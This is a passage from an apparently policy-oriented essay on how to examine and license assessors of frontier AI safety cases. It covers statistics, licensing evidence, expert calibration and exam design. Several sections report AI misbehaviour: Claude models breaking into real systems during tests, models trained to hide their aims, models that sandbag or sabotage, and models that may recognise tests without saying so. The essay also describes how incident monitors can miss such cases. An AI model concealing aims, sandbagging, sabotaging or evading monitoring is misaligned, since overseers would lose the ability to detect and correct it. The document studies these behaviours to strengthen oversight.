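Estimating r is harder still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore behave worse than usual as well as better.

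To test whether the simulation story explained the behaviour, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A candidate should be able to design this kind of comparison, in which only the signs of reality change. They should also see its weakness, which is that the model may have recognised that the edited version was itself a test.

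An assessor can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. No one can reliably measure how often models recognise a test without mentioning it, so assessors can't know this, but an examiner could still ask candidates to explain why it is hard to measure.

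### Safeguards, monitoring and evidence from inside a model

People attack AI systems in tests for different reasons, and Bogen points out that the reason affects who should do the testing. To find unforeseen harms, a developer needs a broad group of people who are free to use the system in realistic ways. To check whether a particular safeguard works, the developer may do better with specialists in the behaviour it is meant to block, working to precise definitions. A candidate should be able to choose the right group and explain why the other would give a misleading answer.

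An assessor would need to know how much a developer's monitoring misses. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three of its four incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found the fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

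The best evidence that this search works is that it found all four known incidents. Its huge size does not show what share of incidents it catches. If that share is d, the chance of catching all four is d⁴, which falls to 5% when d is about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. Even this estimate may be generous, because Anthropic already knew what these four incidents looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

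A candidate should be able to propose a better check, such as hiding several hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. This would give a much narrower estimate of the share of invented incidents the search finds. Specialists could still disagree about whether real ones are harder to spot, especially if a model had tried to conceal them.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help answer questions that behaviour can't, such as whether a model has privately recognised a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) includes secret keeping and opaque reasoning (reasoning that a model does not write down) in its list of relevant abilities. Someone who reads only a model's output can miss both.

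A candidate should be able to explain what an interpretability method measures and ask whether it has ever found a hidden aim that researchers had planted. Anthropic's experiments in training models to misbehave could provide such cases. But a method that finds planted aims might not find one that arose by accident, and nobody has a list of accidental hidden aims to test it on. Interpretability can give an assessor good reasons to suspect a model, but it can't yet justify concluding that the model has no hidden aims, which a safety case would need it to do.

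A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal workings, but its developer can make it unreliable as evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed this reasoning to grading pressure in training, "quite a lot" in his words. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it is doing. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer trained the model before relying on its written reasoning.

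### Security and the company behind the model

Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better alignment might have led the models to stop, but a network engineer could have removed the danger without knowing anything about alignment.

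Assessors sometimes run such tests themselves. A candidate should be able to check a test environment for outside connections instead of relying on the supplier's assurance, and should know when a test justifies allowing one. AISI used to leave internet access on by default in its cybersecurity tests but no longer does. Candidates should also be able to find out who could copy the model's weights (the numbers a developer must protect to prevent theft of the model) and whether the assessor's own computers are secure enough to hold confidential evidence. Examinations for security specialists already cover much of this, but these specialists have less experience of containing a model that is skilled at attacking computer systems.

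Some failures come from the company more than the model. Mowshowitz lists several that Anthropic disclosed, including unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help prevent people from using the models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure made one of the company's past risk ratings look too favourable. An assessor would have to ask who was responsible for the classifiers and what should have alerted them to the gap, because testing the model's knowledge of biology would not explain why nobody noticed it.

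Traditional safety assessors know how to do this. The ISA Working Group expects them to check what people say in interviews against observations, measurements and records, and to follow up clues that suggest a problem. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a version for AI. It consists of:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
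- interview questions for each group, from leaders to the people the system affects
- a scale for grading both the process and its results
- a template for the report

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and asked six experts for their opinions. The method revealed problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But neither system resembles a frontier model, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that a good process causes a good result. A candidate could learn to audit a developer competently today, but how much a clean audit should lower the estimated risk is still a matter of opinion.

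### Whether the settled part is enough

The settled subjects are already enough for a worthwhile examination. Someone who knows them can catch real mistakes by leading developers, such as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer and the missing steps in Google DeepMind's argument about scheming. Such flaws can affect an assessor's conclusion. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had had only the evidence in the original report. An assessor who can't find errors like these shouldn't be reviewing a safety case, and a written exam could identify many such people cheaply.

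The opposing reading starts from METR's October review, which agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough. That reason gets weaker as models improve. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, an assessor has to rely on its aims and the safeguards around it, and knowledge about both is mostly disputed or missing. A candidate could answer the zero-failure calculation correctly and still guess r wrongly, which can turn 3% into 30%.

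AI may also take over the settled part of the work first. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. If models can reliably find gaps in arguments and check the arithmetic, people will be most useful for the judgements that examiners can't yet mark.

Both readings can be right, because a developer needs to remove bad arguments as well as reach a sound verdict. At present the case for examining the settled subjects is stronger, provided that nobody treats a pass as evidence that the holder can judge the unsettled ones. This could change quickly. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are rapidly getting better at AI research, and each improvement makes it harder to base a verdict on what the models can't do.

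Published reviews could help to show whether an examination for assessors would be worthwhile. Researchers could collect every flaw that reviewers have found in frontier safety arguments, then mark which ones would have changed the verdict and which ones a person would catch with settled knowledge alone. If settled knowledge were enough to catch most of the important flaws, an examination would be worth having even if the rest of the field stayed uncertain. METR's reviews are a good place to start, but there are few of them and they mostly concern one company.

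For the missing subjects, developers could build models with hidden abilities or aims and ask teams with competing methods to find what was hidden, without telling them which models were normal. If several methods succeeded on models unlike any the teams had practised on, an assessor could begin to estimate r. Examiners could also mark the same answers to disputed questions separately and compare their marks. If they could not agree on which answers were better, an examination in those subjects would mainly reward candidates for agreeing with their examiner.

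## Whether credentials predict sound judgement

An examination for assessors could have a sensible syllabus and consistent marking and still pass people who judge badly. Researchers have to compare a credential with results to find out whether it identifies good judgement. Economists have done this for licensed occupations, and other researchers have compared experts' reputations with the accuracy of their answers. AI researchers have planted flaws in models to see who can find them.

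### Midwives and home improvements

Some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to have a licence. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared maternal deaths before and after these laws with deaths in places without such a law at the time. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8% and may have slightly reduced infant deaths.

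The setting suits the question unusually well because most women gave birth at home with one attendant, so a death was evidence about that attendant's work, and nobody had regulated midwives before these laws. Anderson and colleagues also tested whether the fall in deaths came from better hygiene in general, which people in the states that passed laws might have learned about sooner. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, and the results for both suggest that it does not explain the fall.

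The 7.5% fall in all maternal deaths understates the effect on midwives' patients, because doctors already attended about half of births in 1900 and midwives' share kept shrinking. If midwives attended a third of births and their patients faced the average risk, deaths among those patients would have fallen by about 22%. That is plausible, because infection during or after labour caused 38% of the maternal deaths in the data, attendants could carry it on their hands, and much of what midwives' trainers taught was ordinary cleanliness. But the overall figure is an average across very different laws, so it does not show which requirements saved lives. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required a recognised school and an examination.

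Licensing did much less for customers on an American website where people hire professionals for jobs such as painting and home renovation. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests made over about eight months. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, which the platform usually took a few days to check before displaying a badge. The badge made no significant difference to whether customers hired them, but a first customer review did. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

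Customers might benefit from licensing without noticing it, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher. Customers did not give detectably better ratings or return to the site more often. Almost all the earlier studies they review find that stricter licensing raises wages or prices. Most also find that quality stays the same or gets worse, including among dentists, physicians and accountants. Teachers are an exception, though the gains in quality went mainly to high-income areas.

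These findings conflict less than they seem to. The midwifery study compares a licence with no licence, while the website study mostly compares strict licensing with lenient licensing. A first licence can keep out people who do not know the basics, but a longer course may mainly keep out people who could have done the job anyway. The studies also measure different outcomes. A homeowner can see whether a wall looks straight but not whether the wiring behind it is safe, and Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss hidden dangers and rare, serious mistakes. Online reviews may also give customers some of the protection that a licence does. The published version of the website study, *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), reports some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes.

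Frontier AI is closer to midwifery in 1900 on most of these points. Its assessors have no licence, the public cannot see how good their work is, and a mistake could kill people. This favours a modest licence that tests settled subjects, such as the structure of arguments and basic statistics. The case for a demanding licence is weaker, because midwives could be taught handwashing, while assessors have no equally reliable method for judging a model's hidden aims. A shortage of assessors would also matter more. When licensing makes a service expensive, customers may turn to a cheaper and worse alternative. For an AI developer, that could mean using no outside assessor at all, which the EU's code already permits if the developer cannot find a qualified one after searching.

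Both studies provide little evidence about rare catastrophes in a small field. Maternal deaths were uncommon too, at about 700 for every 100,000 live births, but the country had millions of births to compare. If unlicensed assessors wrongly cleared a dangerous model in 1% of assessments and licensing halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 assessments by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 assessments a year in total, that would take more than 90 years.

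### How well standing predicts accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) examined whether the experts whom their peers regard most highly also give the most accurate answers. Its participants were 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, who attended six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010.

The participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would do. They answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. The organisers knew the answers, some from experiments not yet published. Participants then saw one another's estimates, usually discussed them, and answered again.

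Workshop participants agreed closely on who the experts were. The correlation between how they rated themselves and how others rated them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even where most of them had only just met. Ratings also rose with years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues compared them with how far each person's answers were from the truth, so a negative correlation means that people with higher ratings did better. These correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

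Standing may still have some predictive value. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so the workshops could easily have missed a modest link. After discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, though one was almost zero. The average, weighted by group size, was about −0.18, which would mean that standing accounts for roughly 3% of the differences in accuracy. A client choosing between two respected candidates would therefore learn very little about their accuracy from knowing which was more respected.

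The workshops compared experts only with other experts, because the organisers had invited people with relevant training. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that experts' estimates were more accurate than laypeople's on all four questions, even when the laypeople were good with numbers. A credential may therefore be more useful for telling experts from laypeople than for ranking experts.

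Some credentials may also be more informative than others. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about managing natural resources. Their titles, ages and types of employer made no clear difference to how well they did. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right. The EU's code for frontier AI accepts either a PhD or recognised publications as evidence that an evaluator is qualified. This study gives slight support for relying on publications and none for relying on academic titles, though estimating the condition of a reef is very different from evaluating a model.

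Experience improves judgement most reliably when people find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, while a safety assessor may wait years or never learn. Long service may therefore be weaker evidence of sound judgement in an assessor than in a forecaster. British guidance nevertheless allows a set number of years in the field to count towards appointment as a lead assessor.

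Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after people discussed and compared their answers. The group's average was usually at least as accurate as its most respected member, though in one workshop that member did slightly better. A developer hiring several assessors might therefore gain more by having them write down separate estimates and then question one another than by searching for the most eminent person available.

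### Cooke's method

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate experts was to test them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, had already developed a method that tests experts and weights their opinions by the results. People use it in aviation, nuclear safety and environmental health, among other fields. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* explains that experts give a middle estimate for each quantity, a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value, and a wider range they think has a 90% chance of containing it. The organisers already know the answers to some of the questions and use these to test the experts.

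The method scores experts on calibration and information. Calibration is whether the true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should. Information is how narrow those ranges are, which matters because an expert could always be right by saying that a failure rate is between 0% and 100%.

To keep the arithmetic short, imagine three experts who answer ten test questions and give only a middle estimate and a 90% range. If their ranges are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% between its bottom and the middle estimate, 45% between the middle estimate and its top, and 5% above it. The method compares these expected shares, written pᵢ, with the shares that actually occurred, sᵢ. For N questions it calculates

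2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

and looks up the result in a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution, here with three degrees of freedom). This gives roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, and that probability is the calibration score. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, here 0.05, has no weight.

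| Expert | True values below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, and above it | Calibration | Information (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |

Expert B gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Now the organisers ask a question to which nobody knows the answer: how likely is it that a certain safeguard misses more than 5% of attacks? A says 40%, B says 2% and C says 60%. Counting everyone equally gives 34%. Cooke's weights give

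0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 60% ≈ 48%

so removing one overconfident voice changes the answer considerably.

Overconfidence like B's is common. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* used the method in three African countries, and every individual expert scored below 0.05 for calibration. Their ranges were too narrow, despite training meant to prevent this. The weighted combination of their answers was well calibrated in each country. This may be partly because the weights were chosen using the same test questions, but it is still striking that a panel could do well when none of its members did. The World Health Organization has used the method on a large scale, in a study of foodborne disease that spread 72 experts over 134 panels (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*).

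Test questions could help readers of frontier AI assessments in the same way. If the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had first estimated some results that were known to the organisers but not to them, their scores would have given readers a reason to trust or ignore their subjective likelihoods. However, a good score would not show that a reviewer can notice a missing premise, and ten questions is a small sample. With a cut-off of 0.05, about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts would be given zero weight by chance.

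### From estimates to verdicts

None of these experts was a safety engineer judging a safety case. Measuring how often different assessors reach the same verdict on the same system, and how many of its known faults each of them finds, would be much more relevant to licensing than any result from ecology or food safety.

Agreement is the easier one to measure, but it can mislead. If two assessors each approve 90% of systems at random, without reading anything, they will still agree 82% of the time:

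0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

An experimenter would have to show agreement well above that level. Even then, the assessors might share a mistake, as the students in Knight and Leveson's programming experiment did. Counting the faults that people find avoids both problems if the experimenter knows which faults are there. AI researchers have begun to run such experiments, though with models instead of safety cases.

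### Searching models for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives an AI model a flaw and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high marks from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when people would prefer a different answer. They taught it 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to hide its aim when asked.

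Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it did not find the aim despite extensive efforts.

This suggests that an assessor's access can matter as much as their skill, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which they needed. AI agents later played the same game, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for searching the training data and examining the inside of the model were both key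 to winning.

Britain's AI Security Institute set a harder test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during tests, on some tasks, and three were harmless but had odd habits that looked suspicious. A second team investigated the models for 160 person-hours and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

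The investigators were also confident in their mistakes. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary of the work, reports that after the first stage they were more than 90% sure that each harmless model was sandbagging. They gave one of the models that really was sandbagging a 25% chance of doing so and called it "the only model that should be deployed". The other team had designed the models to defeat them, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a single team cannot provide reliable error rates, so it would be unfair to conclude that the investigators were bad at their jobs. But a client looking at their qualifications would have had no warning of this result.

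*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a game at Anthropic in January 2026. The team trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and one researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

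The agent's summaries and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading individual high-scoring conversations, where the evidence was plain but had been lost in the averages. Knowing which of 2,100 conversations to read is much closer to an assessor's judgement than anything a multiple-choice exam can test. However, the researcher plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

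### What an auditing game measures

A game tests people on something close to the job itself, whereas a degree or a licence is evidence of what they learned or did earlier. The organisers know the right answer, so they can check the players' answers against it. They can include harmless models to see who raises false alarms, since an assessor could avoid missing any dangerous system by failing every system. If the players also say how sure they are, the organisers can check their calibration, as Cooke does.

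Marks could imagine something like a credential based on this. He told VentureBeat that Anthropic might one day give a new model to people known to be very good at finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide some assurance. How much depends on whether they are as good with real flaws as with planted ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an auditor who finds 80% of planted aims discovers nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance should fall to about 2%:

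(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If the same auditor would find only 30% of aims that arise by accident, it should fall only to about 7%.

There is reason to expect such a gap. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They varied how they planted each behaviour and trained the model not to confess. AI agents found the behaviour in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, averaged across the tools tested. Both groups had the same behaviours, so whether an assessor passes a test can depend heavily on how the examiner built the flawed model. The researchers add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

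A technique that works on one model can also fail on a similar one. Marks and colleagues had learned something about their model's hidden aim by getting it to write as if it were the user. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from a different base in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and the approach essentially failed on it. So someone could do well in an auditing game because they happened to know the right trick for that model.

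Examiners would struggle to collect enough results to rule out luck. If passing required classifying five out of five models correctly, a person who guesses would have a 3% chance of passing, but an auditor who is right 80% of the time would have only a 33% chance. With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, about 2% of guessers and 80% of these auditors would pass. But 20 models would take 640 person-hours at the pace of the first stage of the British game.

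People also can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to compare many of them on one model. Researchers have turned to AI agents partly for these reasons. Anthropic's agents solved the 2025 game 13% of the time when they worked separately and 42% when software pooled the findings of many agents. AuditBench ran its agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Such results are useful for comparing tools but of little use for deciding which people to license, because agents fail in some ways that people do not. They also go out of date. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models now available.

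The agents did make one mistake that human assessors will recognise. They were given summaries that directly described an AuditBench model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but they mistook this for flattery and reported the wrong behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that good evidence did not reliably lead to a correct conclusion. The assessor on the Cambrian lines also had evidence worth pursuing but settled for a convenient reading of it.

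That assessor had to deal with a supplier, a client and pressure to open the project, none of which the games include. The players have no contract to lose, and nobody asks them to soften a finding. They look for a flaw in a model and don't have to decide whether a company's argument covers every serious danger or whether its staff follow its procedures. A high score would not have stopped the licensed tester at Waterloo from redesigning the wiring, and it would not have made the people at Boeing who knew about the failed simulator test tell the FAA.

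## How a licence for frontier AI assessors could be built

A candidate could do well in an auditing game and still give way when a developer's staff press them to close a question. A licence would therefore have to take account of real assessments as well as examination results. This would require supervisors, examiners and practice cases, which the field barely has.

The licence described here is an illustration, and nobody issues one like it. Its pass marks, time limits and numbers of assessments are guesses that a real scheme would have to test. The licence is for people who assess claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do severe harm by scheming. This work is a sensible first category to license because it draws heavily on settled subjects, such as the statistics of tests.

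### Scope and entry

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is the new edition of the international standard for bodies that certify people. It defines the scope of certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that a person can perform competently. The licensed job would be to lead an assessment of whether a named version of a model, with stated tools and safeguards, lacks a stated capability, and to sign the conclusion. Assessing claims about a model's aims or a developer's monitoring would require a different licence.

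The idea of a narrow licence comes from IRSE, but a category tied to one model or one test would be out of date within months. It is safer to define the licence by the kind of claim and add an endorsement for each kind of danger, such as biology or cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar structure, with specialist endorsements on top of a foundation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Under that proposal, people without accreditation could do limited tasks, such as technical analysis, while a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. Likewise, only the lead assessor would need this licence.

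Applicants would have to pass a written exam on the settled subjects, show that they had designed, run or reviewed capability tests, and pass a security check. They would not need a degree, since the Engineering Council lets people prove their knowledge in other ways. They also would not need experience of safety cases, since some of the people who found gaps in the Gemini argument had none.

This category may not last, because as models improve, developers will be able to make fewer honest claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Once no developer can make that claim about a particular capability, the scheme should close the endorsement for it.

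### The checklist and the logbook

IRSE assesses applicants against a checklist for each category. The one below borrows from the ISA Working Group's numbered criteria where it can.

| Criterion | What a successful candidate does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defining the claim | States which model, tools, users and level of capability the claim covers | ISA1, scope and context |
| 2. Routes to harm | Names ways of causing harm that the developer's tests leave out | ISA6, assessing safety analysis |
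| 3. Test results | Checks that the developer set its threshold in advance, and works out what a clean result rules out | New |
| 4. Low scores | Reads failed attempts and decides whether better tools or instructions could change the result | New |
| 5. Test recognition | Explains how the conclusion would change if the model had recognised some of the tests | New |
| 6. Security | Checks what the model could reach during the tests, and protects the evidence | Examinations for security specialists |
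| 7. Judgement | Identifies evidence that would fail together, and justifies each question they close | ISA7, forming a judgement |
| 8. Independence | Reports disagreements, limits on access and conflicts of interest | ISA15, integrity, and the duties of IRSE licence holders |

Candidates would also keep a logbook of four assessments they had carried out under a licensed supervisor, covering at least two developers. Each entry would describe one question the candidate settled, the evidence they accepted and what would have changed their mind. Much of this would be confidential, so the logbook would need a sealed section that examiners read on the developer's premises. Outsiders could still confirm that a candidate had taken part in an assessment if audit reports named the people involved, as the FRONTIER Act would require for annual compliance audits.

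In place of IRSE's workplace assessment, an examiner would sit in on a meeting where the candidate questions a developer's staff about a doubtful result. A second examiner would later choose a question marked as closed in the logbook and ask the candidate to defend closing it. This assessment is the only part of the process that tests behaviour under pressure, and the test is imperfect because everyone in the meeting knows an examiner is there.

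### The practical examination

In the practical examination, candidates would review four fictional dossiers, each with a developer's claim, test plan, sample transcripts and results. Examiners would plant five flaws in each. For example, a developer might have raised its threshold after seeing the score, tested an older version of the model than the one it released, or counted ten tries at the same task as ten independent results.

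Suppose the pass mark is 14 of the 20 flaws. If a candidate has the same chance p of finding each flaw, and finding one does not affect the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from 20. A longer examination with the same 70% pass mark would separate good candidates from weak ones better:

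| Share of flaws the candidate tends to find | Chance of passing with 20 flaws (pass mark 14) | Chance of passing with 50 flaws (pass mark 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 97% |
| 70% | 61% | 57% |
| 60% | 25% | 10% |

Lengthening the examination hardly helps with the middle candidate, whose ability is right at the pass mark. It helps a good deal with the weakest candidate, especially if people can retake the examination. With three attempts, each on a new paper, that candidate would have a 58% chance of passing the short version at least once and a 26% chance of passing the long one.

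The proportion of good assessors among those who pass also depends on who applies. If one candidate in five finds 80% of flaws and the rest find 60%, fewer than half of those who pass the short examination will be from the stronger group. If the examination contains 50 flaws, about 72% of those who pass will be.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the flaws in one dossier are not independent. A candidate who misunderstands the test plan may miss several of them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of flaws by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws in each dossier and ρ is the correlation between a candidate's results on them. If ρ is 0.15, 50 flaws are equivalent to about 21 independent ones when spread over five dossiers and about 31 when spread over ten. Adding dossiers is therefore better than putting more flaws in each one, but ten dossiers at half a day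 each would take a working week.

Candidates could also find most of the flaws by objecting to everything. To prevent this, the dossiers could include 20 passages that look suspicious but are sound, and anyone who wrongly objected to more than four would fail. A careful candidate with a 10% chance of objecting to each sound passage would pass this part 96% of the time, while someone with a 40% chance would pass 5% of the time.

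Candidates will occasionally find real flaws that the examiners did not plant. When a candidate raises an objection the examiners did not expect, two of them should decide whether it is right and, if it is, credit everyone who raised it.

### Leaked cases and AI tools

A leak would do a lot of damage to such a small examination. If a candidate who normally finds 60% of flaws had seen one of the four dossiers with its answers, they would need to find only nine of the 15 flaws in the other three. Their chance of passing would rise from 25% to 61%.

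Examiners could write new dossiers for each sitting, but that is a lot of work for a small field. They could also reuse an old dossier after correcting one of its flaws. A candidate who confidently reports the corrected flaw has probably seen the earlier version.

The dossiers and any confidential material behind them would be worth stealing. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treats both incidents as near misses. A licensing body should keep its examinations on computers with no internet connection and not store developers' secrets if it can examine people without them.

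It is harder to decide whether candidates should be allowed to use AI tools. Assessors will use them at work, so a ban would test candidates under conditions they will rarely face. But if a tool finds 80% of the flaws on its own, a candidate who only copies its answers has a 91% chance of passing.

The examination could have two parts. In a short first part without AI, candidates would show that they can follow an argument and check a calculation. In the second part, all candidates would use the same model on the examiners' computers. The examiners would run that model on the dossiers beforehand and give marks only for finding flaws it missed and rejecting its false alarms, so that the marks measure what the candidate adds. If the model missed too few flaws to fill an examination, that would be a reason to drop this part of the licence.

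Other certifiers are already addressing the use of AI. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC's standard has a new section on using AI in the certification process. In July, Crest, a membership body for cybersecurity firms, began offering independent checks of how firms use AI, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Crest launches additional cyber security AI standard* (2026). Frontier assessors face an additional problem because the best AI tool may come from the developer they are assessing.

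### Decision, complaints and withdrawal

As at IRSE, a separate authoriser would decide whether to award the licence, but here the authoriser should also re-mark a sample of examination answers without seeing the original marks. In such a small field, an AI specialist may well know the candidate, so an experienced assessor from railways or nuclear power might be a better authoriser.

IRSE also audits every assessing agency once a year, using trained auditors who report to a committee, according to its *Forms for Auditors*. The frontier scheme would need similar checks on its examiners.

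Rail Engineer reports that when someone complains about an IRSE licence holder, the institution records the complaint and tells the holder to enter it in their logbook before a sub-committee has decided whether to uphold it. If the frontier scheme copied this process exactly, an AI developer could damage the reputation of an assessor who criticised it just by complaining. The scheme should keep complaints confidential until someone has examined them, unless there is an immediate security risk.

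Assessors could lose the licence for dishonest reporting, concealing a conflict of interest, leaking evidence or repeated careless work. They should not lose it for an honest conclusion that turned out to be wrong, or assessors would avoid the hardest cases. The assessor on the Cambrian lines, who asked the right question but accepted a weak answer, would probably get a period of supervision.

Withdrawing a licence would matter more if the FRONTIER Act passed, because it would be one of the few penalties left for bad work. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would protect licensed verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might otherwise refuse to assess the riskiest systems.

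Complaints will not reveal mistakes that nobody notices. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. The licensing body could do this for one assessment in ten, chosen at random.

### How many assessors the scheme would need

The number of assessors needed depends on how many developers the law covers. Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Six companies signed the White House accord, and others in Europe and China could qualify.

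The FRONTIER Act would require a report on each of the largest developers at least every six months, and a supplementary report within seven days if the organisation decided that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer held. Two assessments a year is therefore a minimum, and the middle estimate below uses four. The figure of four person-months per assessment comes from the review of the Gemini argument. The other figures are assumptions.

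| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Claims per developer that a model lacks a dangerous capability | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Assessments of each claim per year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Person-months per assessment | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **People needed, if each spends 60% of their time on assessments** | **8** | **53** | **240** |
| **Licence holders needed, if one person in three leads assessments** | **3** | **18** | **80** |

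For the middle estimate, the calculation is

8 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 384 person-months = 32 person-years
32 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 53 people

The low and high estimates are unlikely because each would require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic has six METR staff working inside it, and teams of that size at eight developers would total 48 people, close to the middle estimate. But METR's team has a much broader job, so this is only a rough check. Repeating one assessment in ten would take about five more people.

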